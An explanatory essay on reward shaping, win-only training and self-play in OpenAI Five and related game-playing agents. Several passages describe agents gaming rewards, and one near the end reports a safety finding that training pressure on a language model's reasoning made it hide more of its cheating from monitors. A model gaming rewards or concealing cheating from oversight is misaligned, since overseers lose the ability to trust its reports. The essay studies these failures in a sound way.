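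In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the amount of reward sharing at which selfish agents start to cooperate. Each agent kept a fixed part of its own reward and divided the rest among the others, which is equivalent to team spirit. In a game where seven agents harvested apples, they earned 295 in total when each kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. Further sharing brought no clear improvement. On OpenAI's scale, the jump came at a team spirit of about 0.8. This doesn't show that Rerun's final value was right, because the agents had also trained longer by the time they shared more, and the threshold would differ in another game. But it suggests that a small increase in sharing can sometimes change a team's behavior sharply.

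A fully shared reward can also work less well than individual rewards. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, Li and Li (2026) simulated drones that had to complete tasks at different sites without running out of power. As the area and the number of drones grew, drones with individual rewards succeeded more often and in fewer steps than drones with a fully shared reward. Each drone could do useful work alone and received a bonus when the whole team finished, so individual rewards gave the drones little reason to get in each other's way.

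With a shared reward, one agent may also contribute little and still receive full credit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed this in a pair of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems together. One agent planned and the other was supposed to do the reasoning, but during training the second increasingly copied or summarized what the first had written. The training formula also contributed to the problem by favoring conversations with fewer turns, and correcting this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

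Sharing rewards fully from the start can still work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on a single collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. The teams' results improved, and their division of labor became clearer. These agents started from a language model that could already write code and solve problems, while OpenAI Five's heroes started by wandering around the map. That difference fits OpenAI's reason for delaying full sharing until the heroes had learned to fight, though Zarov and colleagues did not compare their method with individual rewards.

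## Could the agents have learned from winning and losing alone?

OpenAI trained two Dota 2 agents whose reward depended only on whether they won or lost, one in the one-against-one game and the other in the five-hero game. Both learned to play fairly well, but much more slowly than agents with a shaped reward, and they finished far below OpenAI's best agents. Researchers working on a smaller strategy game, Generals.io, have since trained a superhuman agent on a win-only reward, so the weak results in Dota 2 may be due more to the size of the experiments than to the reward.

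### How much a distant win counts

With a horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds ahead keeps a fraction of about e^(−t/H) of its value. The table applies this to a hero at the start of a game that its team will win 20 minutes later. The last column shows how much gold, collected immediately, would earn the same reward as the discounted win, at 0.006 per unit of gold.

| Horizon | Share of the win's value that remains | Reward for winning, after discounting | Equivalent in gold |
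|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.13% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 360 seconds | 3.6% | 0.18 | 30 |
| 840 seconds | 24% | 1.2 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 72% | 3.6 | 600 |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, the setting in most of OpenAI's experiments, the reward of 5 for winning is worth about as much early in the game as a single unit of gold. One last hit on an ordinary creep is worth many times more. So during the opening, an agent with this horizon is in effect playing for gold, experience and towers.

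In a win-only run, the agent gets no reward for gold that could outweigh the reward for winning, so even a tiny remaining value would in principle favor the right actions. But the agent learns from its value function's estimates, whose errors would be much larger than 0.13% of a win. This is presumably why OpenAI lengthened the horizon to an hour when it removed the other rewards from the five-hero game.

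Even then, the agent had a reason to prefer fast wins, so it was not simply maximizing its chance of winning. With a one-hour horizon, a win after 20 minutes is worth 72% of its full value when seen from the start of the game, and a win after 45 minutes is worth only 47%.

### Can training make use of rewards that far away?

A long horizon helps only if the training method can connect an action with a result many minutes later. Before OpenAI Five, researchers generally believed that long games would need new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into smaller ones. OpenAI said in June 2018 that its own staff had believed this too. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest horizon had a half-life of half a second, meaning that a reward lost half its value for every half second of delay. In June 2018, OpenAI Five's half-life went up to five minutes.

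The best evidence that PPO could learn from distant rewards is an experiment in which Berner and colleagues lengthened the horizon of a trained agent. They chose an agent that already played well because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. They also kept training one copy with a horizon of 180 seconds as a control, so extra training alone does not explain why the copies with longer horizons did better. They conclude that PPO could accurately assign credit for rewards 6 to 12 minutes away.

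This does not show that a win-only reward would work. All the copies kept the shaped reward, so a longer horizon gave more weight to later towers and gold as well as to winning. Twelve minutes is also only about a quarter of a typical game.

The shaped reward seems to have made a long horizon less important. Rerun, OpenAI's second agent, surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds. Berner and colleagues also list the increase in OpenAI Five's horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to matter. An agent could therefore become superhuman even if the final result had little direct influence on its play for much of the game, because it could learn from gold, towers and the other rewards instead.

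### What one result per game can teach

Without shaped rewards, a team's 100,000 or so decisions in a game share a single result. Suppose a better opening raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. After 10,000 games, the standard error of the measured win rate is half a percentage point, so the improvement is barely distinguishable from luck. If the same opening also brings in an extra 100 gold, a shaped reward can make the benefit detectable in far fewer games.

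PPO does not have to test each change this way, because the value function provides feedback before the game ends. With a win-only reward, this function estimates the chance of winning, ignoring discounting. But the agent first has to learn which situations lead to victory, starting with those near the end of the game and working backward.

OpenAI trained a separate output to predict the winner, and its training illustrates the process. Like the decoders that predicted attacks on buildings, it learned from 34-second slices of a game and used its own later predictions where the actual result was missing. A 45-minute game has about 80 such slices, so information about the result has to pass back from each slice to the one before it until it reaches the opening.

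The method produced sensible predictions. When Berner and colleagues replayed the first game against OG, the estimated chance of winning fell about five minutes in, when the agent quickly lost three heroes. It reached 95% around minute 18, after the agent had killed three of OG's heroes and gathered its own in the middle lane. Even for version 5,000 of Rerun, an early and weak version, the predictions partly reflected which situations favored the agent. But the predictor used the internal state of a network that had learned mainly from shaped rewards. A network trained without them might have taken much longer to represent what matters for winning.

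A win can also reinforce bad moves, because a player in a losing position may still win if the opponent makes a mistake later. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero, a self-play method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, on two small games for which the correct result of every position is known. It found theoretically lost positions that the training data recorded as wins. Such mislabeled positions should be common early in self-play, when both sides play badly. The errors partly average out over many games, which is another reason win-only training needs so much data.

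### The one-against-one experiment

The first agent that OpenAI trained only on winning and losing played the one-against-one game. OpenAI's usual bot had a shaped reward that included last hits and kills. Without these extra rewards, training was about ten times slower, and progress stalled for a while in the middle, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. The agent eventually reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional player, while OpenAI's best one-against-one bot reached 90.

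OpenAI listed this result among its surprises, noting that win-only rewards "can give good performance." The agent trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors (GPUs), far fewer than the 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs used to train the June 2018 five-hero agent.

The 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of reward shaping, because the best bot had also benefited from months of tuning and from additions such as the separately trained creep block. OpenAI also did not report whether the win-only agent was still improving when the experiment ended. The tenfold slowdown is more informative, although it comes from a brief summary without a published learning curve.

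### The five-hero experiment

The second experiment used the full five-hero game. The win-only agent reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a scripted bot rated about 100, but it needed far more training data than an agent with the shaped reward. Berner and colleagues call its success surprising.

The agent's openings were weak, but OpenAI's researchers judged from watching its games that it had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This would be expected if the agent first learned which actions matter in the final minutes and then worked backward. A fight beside the enemy's ancient often decides the game within a minute or two, while half an hour of later decisions can undo the effect of a good opening. The time weighting in the shaped reward emphasized the early game instead.

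A rating of 155 is still about 100 points below the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. The experiment was small and covered only early training, so it does not show whether the win-only agent would have closed that gap or stopped improving.

The two agents differed in horizon as well as in reward. The win-only agent had a horizon of an hour, and the shaped agent had one of 180 seconds. A long horizon can slow early learning by itself, because each action's estimated value includes the effects of many later events. A run with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have shown how much of the slowdown came from the horizon.

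Removing the intermediate rewards also removed every reward that went to a single hero. All five heroes win or lose together, so the win-only agent in effect trained with a team spirit of 1 from its first game. In the separate team spirit experiment, agents learned fastest at first when each hero kept its own rewards. Some of the win-only agent's slow start may therefore come from the difficulty of working out which hero's actions had helped, rather than when the helpful actions happened.

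Elsewhere in their paper, Berner and colleagues write that the additional rewards were "important for successful training." The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these rewards made early training much faster. It leaves open whether an agent needed them to reach the level of world champions.

### A superhuman agent without shaping

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent on winning and losing alone, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Generals.io is a browser game in which two players fight on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Their armies grow faster the more territory they hold, fog hides most of the map, and a player wins by capturing the cell that holds the opponent's general. Straka and colleagues used PPO, as OpenAI did, with no human games, and their agent played only against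 its current self. They set the discount factor to 1, so a win counted in full no matter how many turns away it was.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent played on the public ranking ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated human players were 189–67 and 32–18.

The agent did need one kind of help, which was to start with easier games. In a normal game the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never finds and captures the enemy general. Straka and colleagues found that training directly on such games was ineffective. They began with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance over five stages. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

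The Generals.io team put no knowledge of good play into the reward, but it did put some into the training games, much as OpenAI did by including games with a weakened Roshan.

To measure what shaping would have added, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents, four with the win-only reward and four with additional rewards for having a larger army and more land than the opponent. The additional reward at each step was the change in a score Φ:

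Φ(after the move) − Φ(before the move)

If a player has 25% more troops than the opponent, the army part of Φ is about 0.14. A player that builds such a lead gains 0.14 in reward and loses it if the lead disappears. Over a whole game these changes add up to a constant, because the researchers set Φ to zero at the end. The shaping therefore provably leaves the best way to play unchanged, a guarantee that OpenAI Five's reward lacked.

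The shaped agents were slightly behind for about the first 1,500 rounds of training, possibly because a direct attack wins when the generals start a few cells apart, and rewards for land and troops distract the agents from attacking. They then pulled ahead, and after 24 hours they led by 150 Elo points on average and won 75% of head-to-head games. After 48 hours, their lead had shrunk to about 90 points, and they won 65% of head-to-head games.

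The individual results behind that average varied widely. Straka and colleagues paired each shaped agent with a win-only agent that started from the same random seed. After 48 hours, the win-only agent had caught up completely in two pairs, but in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points.

The researchers expect the advantage of shaping to shrink further with more training. Their final agent, which trained on roughly ten times as much data, showed that a win-only reward was enough for superhuman play in this game. That result is consistent with their expectation, but they did not train a shaped agent at the same scale, so it is unknown whether shaping would have made the agent better still.

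### The earlier agent that attacked too much

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had judged win-only training less favorably. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate human players, using 16,320 games that involved highly rated players, and then improved it through self-play. When rewarded only for winning, the agent soon settled into gathering one big army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. When also rewarded for leads in land, troops and castles (cells that produce troops), it built up an advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. The shaped version won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

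The difference was smaller against a third opponent, the original imitation of human players, which the shaped agent beat in 73.6% of games and the unshaped agent in 68.8%. Much of shaping's benefit seems to have come from exploiting the unshaped agent's particular weakness. The margin of error of about two percentage points accounts for luck in these games, but not for differences between training runs.

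This shaping also used a formula that leaves the best way of playing unchanged. In theory, then, the same way of playing was best for the unshaped agent, but it had not learned it. The 2026 agent supports that reading, since it trained without shaping and did not remain stuck in easily beaten attacks. It won 22 of 23 games against the best 2025 agent and lost the other to a connection failure.

But the two projects differed in more than the reward. The 2026 agent used about 19 times as much GPU time as the 2025 one, on newer chips, with a different network and a much faster simulator. It also played with an average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which made it stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that this average preserves ways of handling opponents that the agent no longer meets in self-play. Any of these changes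 may have helped against the earlier agent's one-sided style.

### When win-only training failed

*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ding (2026), describes a set of two-player tests, first published in 2024, built on fighting games such as *Street Fighter II*. The natural reward was again +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, but this time standard methods, most of them based on PPO, could not learn to play well from it. The researchers therefore rewarded agents for damaging the opponent and penalized them for taking damage, with a bonus for winning.

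Ding mentions the failure as a reason for the choice of reward, so it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. It is still useful because fighting games are short. If game length were the main obstacle, a win-only reward should have worked better in them than in Dota 2.

### What separates the successes from the failures

An agent can learn from victories only if some games end in one. In self-play, one of two equally bad players can still win, as long as they play to a finish. Straka and colleagues stopped any game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both sides a reward of zero, so two agents that never found each other's general learned nothing. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a similar problem in Indian Rummy, where a player must arrange 13 cards into valid groups to win, and players who move at random almost never do.

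A Dota 2 game between two aimless teams can still end, because the creeps march toward the enemy base whatever the heroes do. A hero that happens to help its creeps can change the result. This may be why the agents OpenAI trained only on winning and losing began to learn without anything like the shorter distances in Generals.io. OpenAI also randomly varied the heroes' starting strength, which may have helped by making some games one-sided.

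Chance wins do not explain the other cases, because a round of *Street Fighter II* nearly always has a winner and the 2025 Generals.io agent could already beat average players before self-play began. The Generals.io agent won easily, but it learned a crude way to do it. Easier starting positions or human examples mainly solve the problem of getting a first win, which is separate from working out which parts of a win were good play.

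The amount of training matters more for the second. The 2026 Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns, or roughly 55 million full-length games, according to its published settings. Ding's agent for the single-player version of *Street Fighter II* trained for about 200 million steps. If the failed win-only attempts were about that long, they may have ended too soon. The fighting agents also had to learn from images of the screen, while the Dota 2 and Generals.io agents received positions and other information as numbers. With win-only rewards, the fighting agents had to learn both to interpret the screen and to choose their actions from a single result per round.

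Longer games still take more computation to learn. The superhuman result came from Generals.io, where a self-play game lasted only about 730 turns. That is less than a hundredth of the number of decisions a Dota 2 team makes before each win or loss.

The one-against-one experiment gives a very rough estimate of how much computing a strong win-only team might have needed. If training without shaping took ten times as much computing as Rerun, in line with the slowdown for one hero, the total would be about 1,500 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice what OpenAI Five had used by the match against OG. The longer game and the lack of individual feedback could make the real figure much higher. But shaping's advantage in Generals.io shrank as training went on, so a slowdown measured early could overstate the computing needed for the whole run. Berner and colleagues left the trade-off to future work.

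## When does a dense reward teach the wrong thing?

A dense reward teaches the wrong thing when an agent can earn more of it without getting closer to a win. Designers can rule this out by giving the added rewards a particular mathematical form, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved never changes which policy is best. OpenAI Five's reward function did not have this form. In at least one case the agent's reward did not track its chance of winning, but the agent also learned to beat good players despite a serious mistake in the reward.

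### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

The designer first gives every state s of the game a score Φ(s), called its potential. The score can be any function of the state, such as an estimate of how good the position is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it reaches a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves.

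To see why this bonus cannot mislead an agent, add up the discounted bonuses over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where the game starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this holds for imperfect policies too. An agent that comes close to maximizing the shaped reward therefore comes equally close to maximizing the original one.

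The guarantee holds even for a useless potential, so designers still have to choose a good one. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best possible play. A best move would then earn zero on average, and a mistake would lower the agent's reward immediately instead of many minutes later. Nobody knows these values in advance, but an estimate can help. In one example Klassen presents, an agent crosses a grid, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. The potential was the negative of the number of steps remaining, estimated from the distance to the goal. OpenAI's list of rewards for gold, health and towers was a similar estimate, made by people who knew Dota 2.

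Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless, but *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) explains that any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a reward lacks a guarantee, but it may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by working out all the changes that leave the best policies of a given task intact.

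### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

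Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1, and the final step into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions, such a move earns 2. A move to the left still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes right and comes back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

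In the potential-based version, Φ rises by 3 with each position to the right. A move to the right still earns the extra 3, but a move to the left subtracts 3. Going back and forth then gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added the shaping reward.

An error in a reward can have no effect on the best policy up to some threshold and ruin it just beyond. With a one-way bonus of b for each move to the right, a round trip earns b − 2. The agent still does best by going straight to the goal if b is 1.9, but if b is 2.1, it does best by making round trips forever and never reaching the goal.

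### What holds for several learning agents

With several learning agents, there is usually no single best policy, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, according to *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026).

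It follows from the single-agent theorem that a potential-based bonus does not change the equilibria of a multi-agent game. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent task, in which the bonus cannot change its best policies.

Abboud and Gal prove a similar result for another kind of dense reward. Their method replaces a reward that arrives too rarely to learn from easily with one that a neural network learns by comparing pairs of recorded stretches of play. If the new reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the original, the equilibria stay the same.

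Their proof requires a game without chance events, because with chance, the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a new reward makes them worth 0, 1 and 10. The order is the same, but a gamble with even odds of the best and worst outcomes was worth as much as the middle one and is now worth five times as much. The proof also treats the other agents' actions as predictable, while the agents in the experiments, like OpenAI Five, chose their actions at random from learned probabilities. The network also only approximates the correct order, so the theorem is more a reason to try the method than a guarantee of what it will do.

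A potential-based bonus preserves all the equilibria, good and bad, but that also doesn't determine which one the agents will learn. Suppose that two heroes each decide whether to attack a tower or collect gold. If both attack, each earns 4. A hero that attacks alone loses 2, and a hero that collects gold earns 1 whatever the other does. If neither hero chooses at random, there are two equilibria, one where both attack and one where both collect gold. Attacking is better for a hero only if its partner attacks more than half the time, so heroes that rarely attack at first will learn to collect gold and keep doing it, even though both would earn more by attacking together.

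This matters less in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result. Generals.io is such a game, and Straka and colleagues trained their shaped agents for it with a potential-based reward. Dota 2 also has two opposing sides, but each side has five heroes that learned from separate rewards. A team can therefore settle into a poor strategy that no hero gains by abandoning on its own, which may be what happened when OpenAI's agents kept all five heroes in one lane.

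Abboud and Gal ran into a problem of this kind in experiments where up to 32 agents had to reach one goal after another on a grid without colliding. An agent earned 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint along its route. Without enough exploration, agents could end up stepping back and forth, which earned the reward on about half their moves, even though following the route would have earned more. Early in training the agents often blocked each other, so the network that learned the new reward was trained on only a narrow range of behavior, and its reward then reinforced that behavior. More random exploration reduced the problem.

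The experiments also show that the guarantee has little to do with learning speed. When the environment gave its reward only every 20 steps, teams of 16 and 32 agents did better with the learned reward than with a potential-based bonus computed from distance to the goal. Only the distance bonus had the exact guarantee, but it ignored the obstacles that covered 30% of the map, which may have made it a poor guide.

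### Where OpenAI Five's reward departs from the theorem

Berner and colleagues do not give their reasons for saying that the guarantee did not apply to OpenAI Five. One is visible in dfarhi's description of the 2018 reward function, in which a hero's reward was simply the rise in its score from one moment to the next. That differs slightly from the potential-based form:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

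The part in brackets is the harmless bonus. The rest is an extra reward at every step, proportional to the hero's current score, so it favors staying in high-scoring states. With a horizon of 180 seconds, 1 − γ is only about 0.0007. But a hero takes 7.5 steps a second, so over three minutes these rewards add up to roughly the score itself, before discounting.

For example, a hero that recovers all its mana gains a reward of 0.75 and loses the same amount when it uses the mana up. If it uses the mana a minute later, discounting reduces the loss to 72%, leaving a net gain of 0.21. In the potential-based form, the net effect would be exactly zero. With the later horizon of 840 seconds, the gain shrinks to 0.05, so lengthening the horizon also reduced this distortion.

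The gold reward departs further from the theorem. Heroes lost no reward when they spent gold, so the score behaved like a running total of all the gold a hero had ever received. Such a total can serve as a potential only if the agent loses all of that reward when the game ends, as the shaped Generals.io agents did. OpenAI Five's heroes kept the reward, so a win after collecting a lot of gold earned more reward than the same win without it.

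A reward for gold could in principle lead a team to postpone a victory. Suppose that 30 minutes into a game, a team can either destroy the enemy's ancient immediately or collect gold for five more minutes and then win just as surely. Under the final reward function, with a horizon of 840 seconds, waiting lowers each hero's reward for the win from about 6.1 to 4.1. To make up the difference, a hero would need to collect about 2,100 more gold than the average enemy hero in those five minutes, or about 410 a minute. With a horizon of 180 seconds, it would need about 8,600 more. The longer horizon therefore reduced the incentive to finish the game quickly, even as it gave victory more influence on early play.

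OpenAI does not report any such stalling, and the agent's wins in 2019 were mostly quick. In a real game, waiting also gives the enemy a chance to recover. The calculation shows that the reward function could conflict with winning, but it does not show that the agent exploited this conflict.

Two of OpenAI's other adjustments would have been harmless by themselves. One subtracted the enemy's average score from a hero's own score, and the other, team spirit, mixed a hero's score with its team's average. If the original scores had been proper potentials, the adjusted scores would have been too. The time weighting breaks the potential form, because a hero that loses health and recovers it a minute later gets back about 5% less reward than it lost, even without discounting. The penalty for dying also breaks it, because a hero did not get that reward back when it returned to life.

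### A change that won more games for the same reward

The best evidence that OpenAI Five's reward did not always match its chance of winning came from an accidental discovery. The network contained 128 parameters left over from the brief experiment with random team spirit. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version, a lead of a little over one TrueSkill point.

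The shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why months of training had not produced the improvement, because PPO adjusts the network to increase shaped reward and the improvement did not increase it.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the shaped reward includes the reward for winning. A win gives each hero 5, and a loss gives it −5 once the other team's reward is subtracted. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 55% should therefore add about 0.5 to a hero's average reward, before discounting. If the total stayed the same, the modified agent must have received about 0.5 less from gold, towers and the other terms. Alternatively, the measurements may have been too rough to detect the difference. Berner and colleagues give no figures for the reward.

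The team also does not know why zero was special. The 128 parameters had the same effect on every input, so the network could have achieved the same result by adjusting other parameters. When the team moved the 128 parameters in other random directions, the agent always got worse. PPO takes small steps, so it might have missed the change even if setting the parameters to zero raised the reward, for example if moving them only partway to zero made the agent weaker.

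In another case, the reward and the results moved together. When Rerun's heroes began using the Divine Rapier, both the agent's reward and its TrueSkill rating fell. Frequent rewards also did not always produce expert skill. According to OpenAI, the commentator Blitz judged OpenAI Five's last-hitting in June 2018 to be about average for a Dota player, even though last hits brought gold and had their own reward term. Its decisions about larger objectives, such as when to attack towers, already matched a common professional strategy.

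### A serious bug that did little damage

The bug that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25 was a much bigger mistake than a slightly wrong weight, because it penalized gaining experience, which the reward function was supposed to encourage. OpenAI's June 2018 agent trained with the bug and still won two of its first three games against each of two teams, an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional team in the 99th. OpenAI commented that "it's possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs."

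OpenAI compared this agent with one trained after the team had fixed the bug. But the team had also fixed other problems, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison does not show how much the level-25 penalty hurt the agent's performance.

The penalty probably did little harm. Level 25 was then the highest level in the game, and heroes reach it late, if at all. The agent's wins that summer took between 15 and 32 minutes. When heroes on both teams did reach level 25, subtracting the enemy's reward canceled much of the penalty. An agent could also avoid the penalty by winning sooner, which is a reasonable thing to learn. The bicycle agent, by contrast, could collect its faulty reward from the start and repeat the behavior indefinitely.

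Despite the bug, further training made OpenAI Five better at winning, up to the level of the world champions. People had chosen its reward weights by judgment, with no guarantee that they were safe, and had got at least one term badly wrong. OpenAI Five is therefore a counterexample to the strongest version of the common worry that designed goals are brittle. On this view, a small error in a reward becomes more harmful as an agent gets better at maximizing it, because the agent finds ever more extreme ways to exploit the error.

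OpenAI never relied on the shaped reward alone. Throughout training, a separate group of computers produced a new TrueSkill rating every 750 games, or about every two hours. These ratings depended only on wins and losses. If a change to the game or the training settings lowered them, the team could undo it. The team also adjusted some reward weights during training. PPO maximized the shaped reward, but people chose which versions and settings to keep, and their goal was to win.

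The reply is strong, but Rerun weakens it somewhat. OpenAI changed only four training settings during that run, largely on a schedule planned in advance, and reports no corrections to the reward weights. Rerun still surpassed the original agent. But it used a reward function and settings that the team had already tested for ten months, so it doesn't show that a first attempt at a reward would have worked without human oversight.

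Constant measurement also did not prevent the level-25 bug. The agent's rating kept rising while the bug was in place, so the ratings showed no sign of a mistake. Researchers can detect a reward that makes an agent worse by measuring wins, but they can easily miss one that only slows the agent's improvement.

Measurement helps even less when it tracks a sign of the problem instead of the problem itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a language model's written reasoning. The pressure cut the model's use of words related to cheating by 61%, but the share of its cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

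Dota 2 is an unusually favorable case for dense rewards because the game itself decides who won, which makes the real goal easy to measure. A direct test of brittleness would train several agents with increasingly distorted rewards and record when they start to lose, but OpenAI published no such experiment. The results could be very different in another game, since reassigning a single extra reward ruined the score of Urgun and Gungor's Overcooked agents.

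## What did self-play fail to teach?

Self-play did not prepare OpenAI's agents for strategies that their copies never used. Human players beat the one-against-one bot with unusual items and tricks, and two professional teams beat OpenAI Five in August 2018. In April 2019, OpenAI Five won more than 99% of its games against the public. But later attacks on Go programs show that a superhuman agent can do that well and still lose almost every game to an opponent that knows its weakness.

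### Why copies leave gaps

An agent cannot practice against a tactic that its opponents never use, just as it cannot learn from a reward for an event that never happens in training. If it later faces that tactic, its response depends on what it learned in other situations. Even if the tactic appears in one training game out of a million, the benefit of a better response is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between games.

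The tactics that appear in self-play depend on the agent's own habits. A copy adopts a tactic only if it finds it by chance and earns more reward by using it. The one-against-one bot learned to counter baiting because its copies baited constantly, but none of them could buy the early magic wand that Pajkatt used to beat the bot.

In theory, self-play can produce a policy without such gaps. In a two-player game where the sides start on equal terms and one's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat a Nash equilibrium policy on average. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. In one version, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies, and the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

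Berner and colleagues call their method similar in spirit to fictitious play, but the guarantee does not cover OpenAI Five. They used the agent's latest policy instead of an average, and PPO moves toward a better answer in small steps, so it may never find the best one.

### How the public beat the one-against-one bot

OpenAI patched the gap that Pajkatt had exploited by adding the early wand to the allowed item lists. It also set up the bot at The International in August 2017 and let visitors try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three groups:

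- Some players led creeps around the map. They attracted the bot's creeps just as these appeared, and repeated this until dozens were chasing them. The bot's tower eventually fell through attrition.
- Others bought early speed. Two cheap items, the orb of venom and wind lace, gave them a large speed advantage at level 1 and a quick first kill. They then had to use this lead to get the second kill they needed to win.
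- Several strong players killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time. They had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 on a scale where 58% of players are below 3,000.

These methods probably worked for different reasons. The bot's copies could always have led creeps around, since that only takes movement, but a copy that did so would have given up last hits for a much later benefit. The speed items resemble the wand, because copies could not try a combination that their item lists left out. The bot used the raze spells itself, so players who beat it with them may have done so more through precise execution than through surprise.

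The visitors played a thousand games, a tiny number compared with the bot's training, but the bot they faced did not change from one game to the next. Anyone who noticed a weakness could exploit it again. In self-play, a copy of the bot has to beat an opponent that keeps learning.

OpenAI wrote that it could fix these weaknesses the same way as Pajkatt's. For the speed items, this would mean adding them to the lists so that copies would use them and learn to defend against them. Such a patch teaches the answer to only one trick, and it is targeted training even if the reward stays the same, because people identify the missing skill and change the training games to teach it.

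For the five-hero game, OpenAI expected to need an agent that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen." Some of the tricks would do less damage there, because the game doesn't end after two kills or the loss of one tower. But there are far more unfamiliar situations to prepare for. If every hero had 30 possible item lists, there would be 900 combinations for two heroes and about 590 trillion for ten. OpenAI could not add these to training one at a time, so it varied items and other conditions at random.

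### The two defeats at The International

PaiN Gaming, which beat OpenAI Five on August 22, 2018, was one of the world's top 18 teams, and its players had won an average of $350,000 in tournaments. The Chinese stars who beat the agent the next day had won about $1 million each. A third party chose the hero line-ups for both games, so the agent could not use its own selection program. OpenAI said the agent maintained a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

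The agent fought well but fell behind in resources. WIRED's *Pro-‘Dota 2’ Players Fend off Elon Musk’s AI Bots—for Now* (2018) reported that it killed more heroes than paiN did but wasted opportunities to gather and direct its resources. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) reported that in both games the agent usually kept pace on kills but very rarely on gold. Both human teams also spent some time trapping the agent's heroes in situations it had not learned to escape.

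In the second game, one human player gathered resources while the other four kept the agent's heroes busy. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* reported that the agent did not seem to notice, and that the enriched hero later helped to destroy the agent's team. Humans commonly play this way, but the agent's copies gave even their support heroes a lot of gold that summer. The agent may therefore rarely have faced a team that put so much into one hero, though nobody tested this explanation.

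Susan Zhang, an engineer on the project, gave WIRED a different explanation. She said that the agents lacked "any mechanism to 'plan' for more than 14 minutes at a time," and that this contributed to their weak long-term strategy. Fourteen minutes was the agent's longest horizon, but rewards beyond it still counted, and one 28 minutes away kept 14% of its value.

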